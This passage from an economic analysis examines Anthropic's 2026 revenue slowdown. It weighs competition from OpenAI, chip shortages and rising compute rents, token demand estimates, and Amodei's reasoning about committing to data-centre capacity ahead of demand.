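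Mowshowitz gives most weight to competition. He writes that people disliked Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, that its stronger Fable model had problems over data retention, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. OpenAI's 32% jump in enterprise revenue in July fits this explanation, as do OpenRouter's token rankings for the week ending 18 August, which placed GPT-5.6 Luna third and Claude Opus 5 ninth. However, Luna is so cheap that its token rank overstates its revenue.

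If competition alone explained Anthropic's slowdown, its combined revenue with OpenAI would have kept growing as fast as before. An estimate by You and Bye puts the combined figure at around $55 billion at the end of March, which implies growth of about 22% a month in the first quarter and 18% a month from then until the end of July. That growth was slowing, but much less than Anthropic's own growth later did. You and Bye warn against taking such calculations literally. OpenAI's revenue for August and September would be a better test. If its growth sped up while Anthropic's revenue barely grew, customers were mostly changing suppliers.

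### Scarce computing power

A shortage of chips can also hold back revenue by limiting how many tokens a company can sell. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could have produced at the end of 2025 if they had all run Kimi K2.6, a large open model. The estimate was about 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input, which is common in long coding sessions. Agents are therefore much more likely than ordinary chatbots to run into a shortage.

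Epoch AI estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year, while capacity grows 3.4-fold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity would almost triple every year.

Epoch AI based its demand range on the assumption that all of the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. This is the assumption in the last row of the earlier table, that later adopters will match the first ones. If typical developers use a twentieth as much, the top of the range falls from 4 billion tokens a second to 200 million, and even the long-session estimate of supply would be enough to meet demand. Meta's total also included tokens that employees used in order to climb the leaderboard.

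Still, Anthropic was clearly short of computing power. It cut customers' allowances at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company had also asked cloud providers for more capacity than they were willing to supply. Tunguz reports that short-term rents for AI chips rose from $3 an hour to $12 or $13 within six months. He estimates that Anthropic's average cost per chip-hour rose from $3.10 to $5.65, though the true figure could be anywhere from $3.45 to $8.29.

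Token prices have fallen despite a chip shortage, partly because one chip-hour yields more tokens when customers choose smaller models, and partly because competition with OpenAI made it hard for Anthropic to pass on its costs. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity and made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It could get chips, but only at a high price, so the shortage probably hurt its profits more than its sales that quarter.

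Competition therefore looks like the largest cause of the summer slowdown, and slower growth in coding use also seems to have contributed. Customers outside the top five increased their spending by nearly two thirds in three months, so the accounts don't show that adopters in general were saturated.

### Buying capacity before demand arrives

AI companies have to commit to data centres a year or more before they can use them. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei explained why he didn't buy as much computing power as his own forecasts might justify. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If the company bought $1 trillion a year of computing for that date and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. The same would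 happen if revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, or took a year longer to reach $1 trillion.

Diffusion makes the date especially hard to predict. In the Bass example, 15% of eventual users have adopted after two years and 33% after three. A company that builds for the third year's customers when the market is running a year behind will have less than half the revenue it planned for, even if it forecast the eventual market correctly.

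So far, the first part of Amodei's extrapolation has held up well. Sacra's figure for October, $80 billion, is nearly nine times the figure at the end of 2025, and two months remain to reach $100 billion. Amodei guessed in February that growth would slow somewhat during the year.

He also found it hard to imagine that AI wouldn't bring in trillions of dollars a year before 2030. For OpenAI and Anthropic alone to reach $2 trillion by the end of 2029, their combined annual revenue would have to multiply by about 2.4 each year from August 2026. It has grown faster than that in every recent year, but no company has sustained that rate from such a high starting point. You and Bye note that if frontier AI revenue kept tripling each year, it would match today's world economy in about six years, so growth must eventually slow unless AI transforms the economy.

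Buying too little capacity also costs money. If Anthropic paid $12.50 an hour for all $5 billion of its short-term capacity, the same chip-hours at $3.10 would have cost about $1.2 billion, so buying too little would have cost it nearly $4 billion in one quarter. A company with over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments can survive that. Amodei's argument still holds, because the company could not survive a trillion-dollar contract without the customers to pay for it.

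By November the company had nevertheless committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, running as late as 2045. It expects about half of that to fall due before 2031, an average of roughly $105 billion a year, which is more than its October run-rate. It owes $69.8 billion in the year from September 2026, while customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future purchases. Its available funds would cover about two years of payments at that level even if it earned nothing, but after that it depends on growth that customers haven't contracted for.

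Some of the contracts are easier to cancel than others. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX could reach $3.1 billion a month and $120.5 billion by the end of 2029, but Fried reports that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. If demand came late, Anthropic could leave after paying about $9 billion for the notice period. But SpaceX could also cancel when chips are scarce and Anthropic needs them most.
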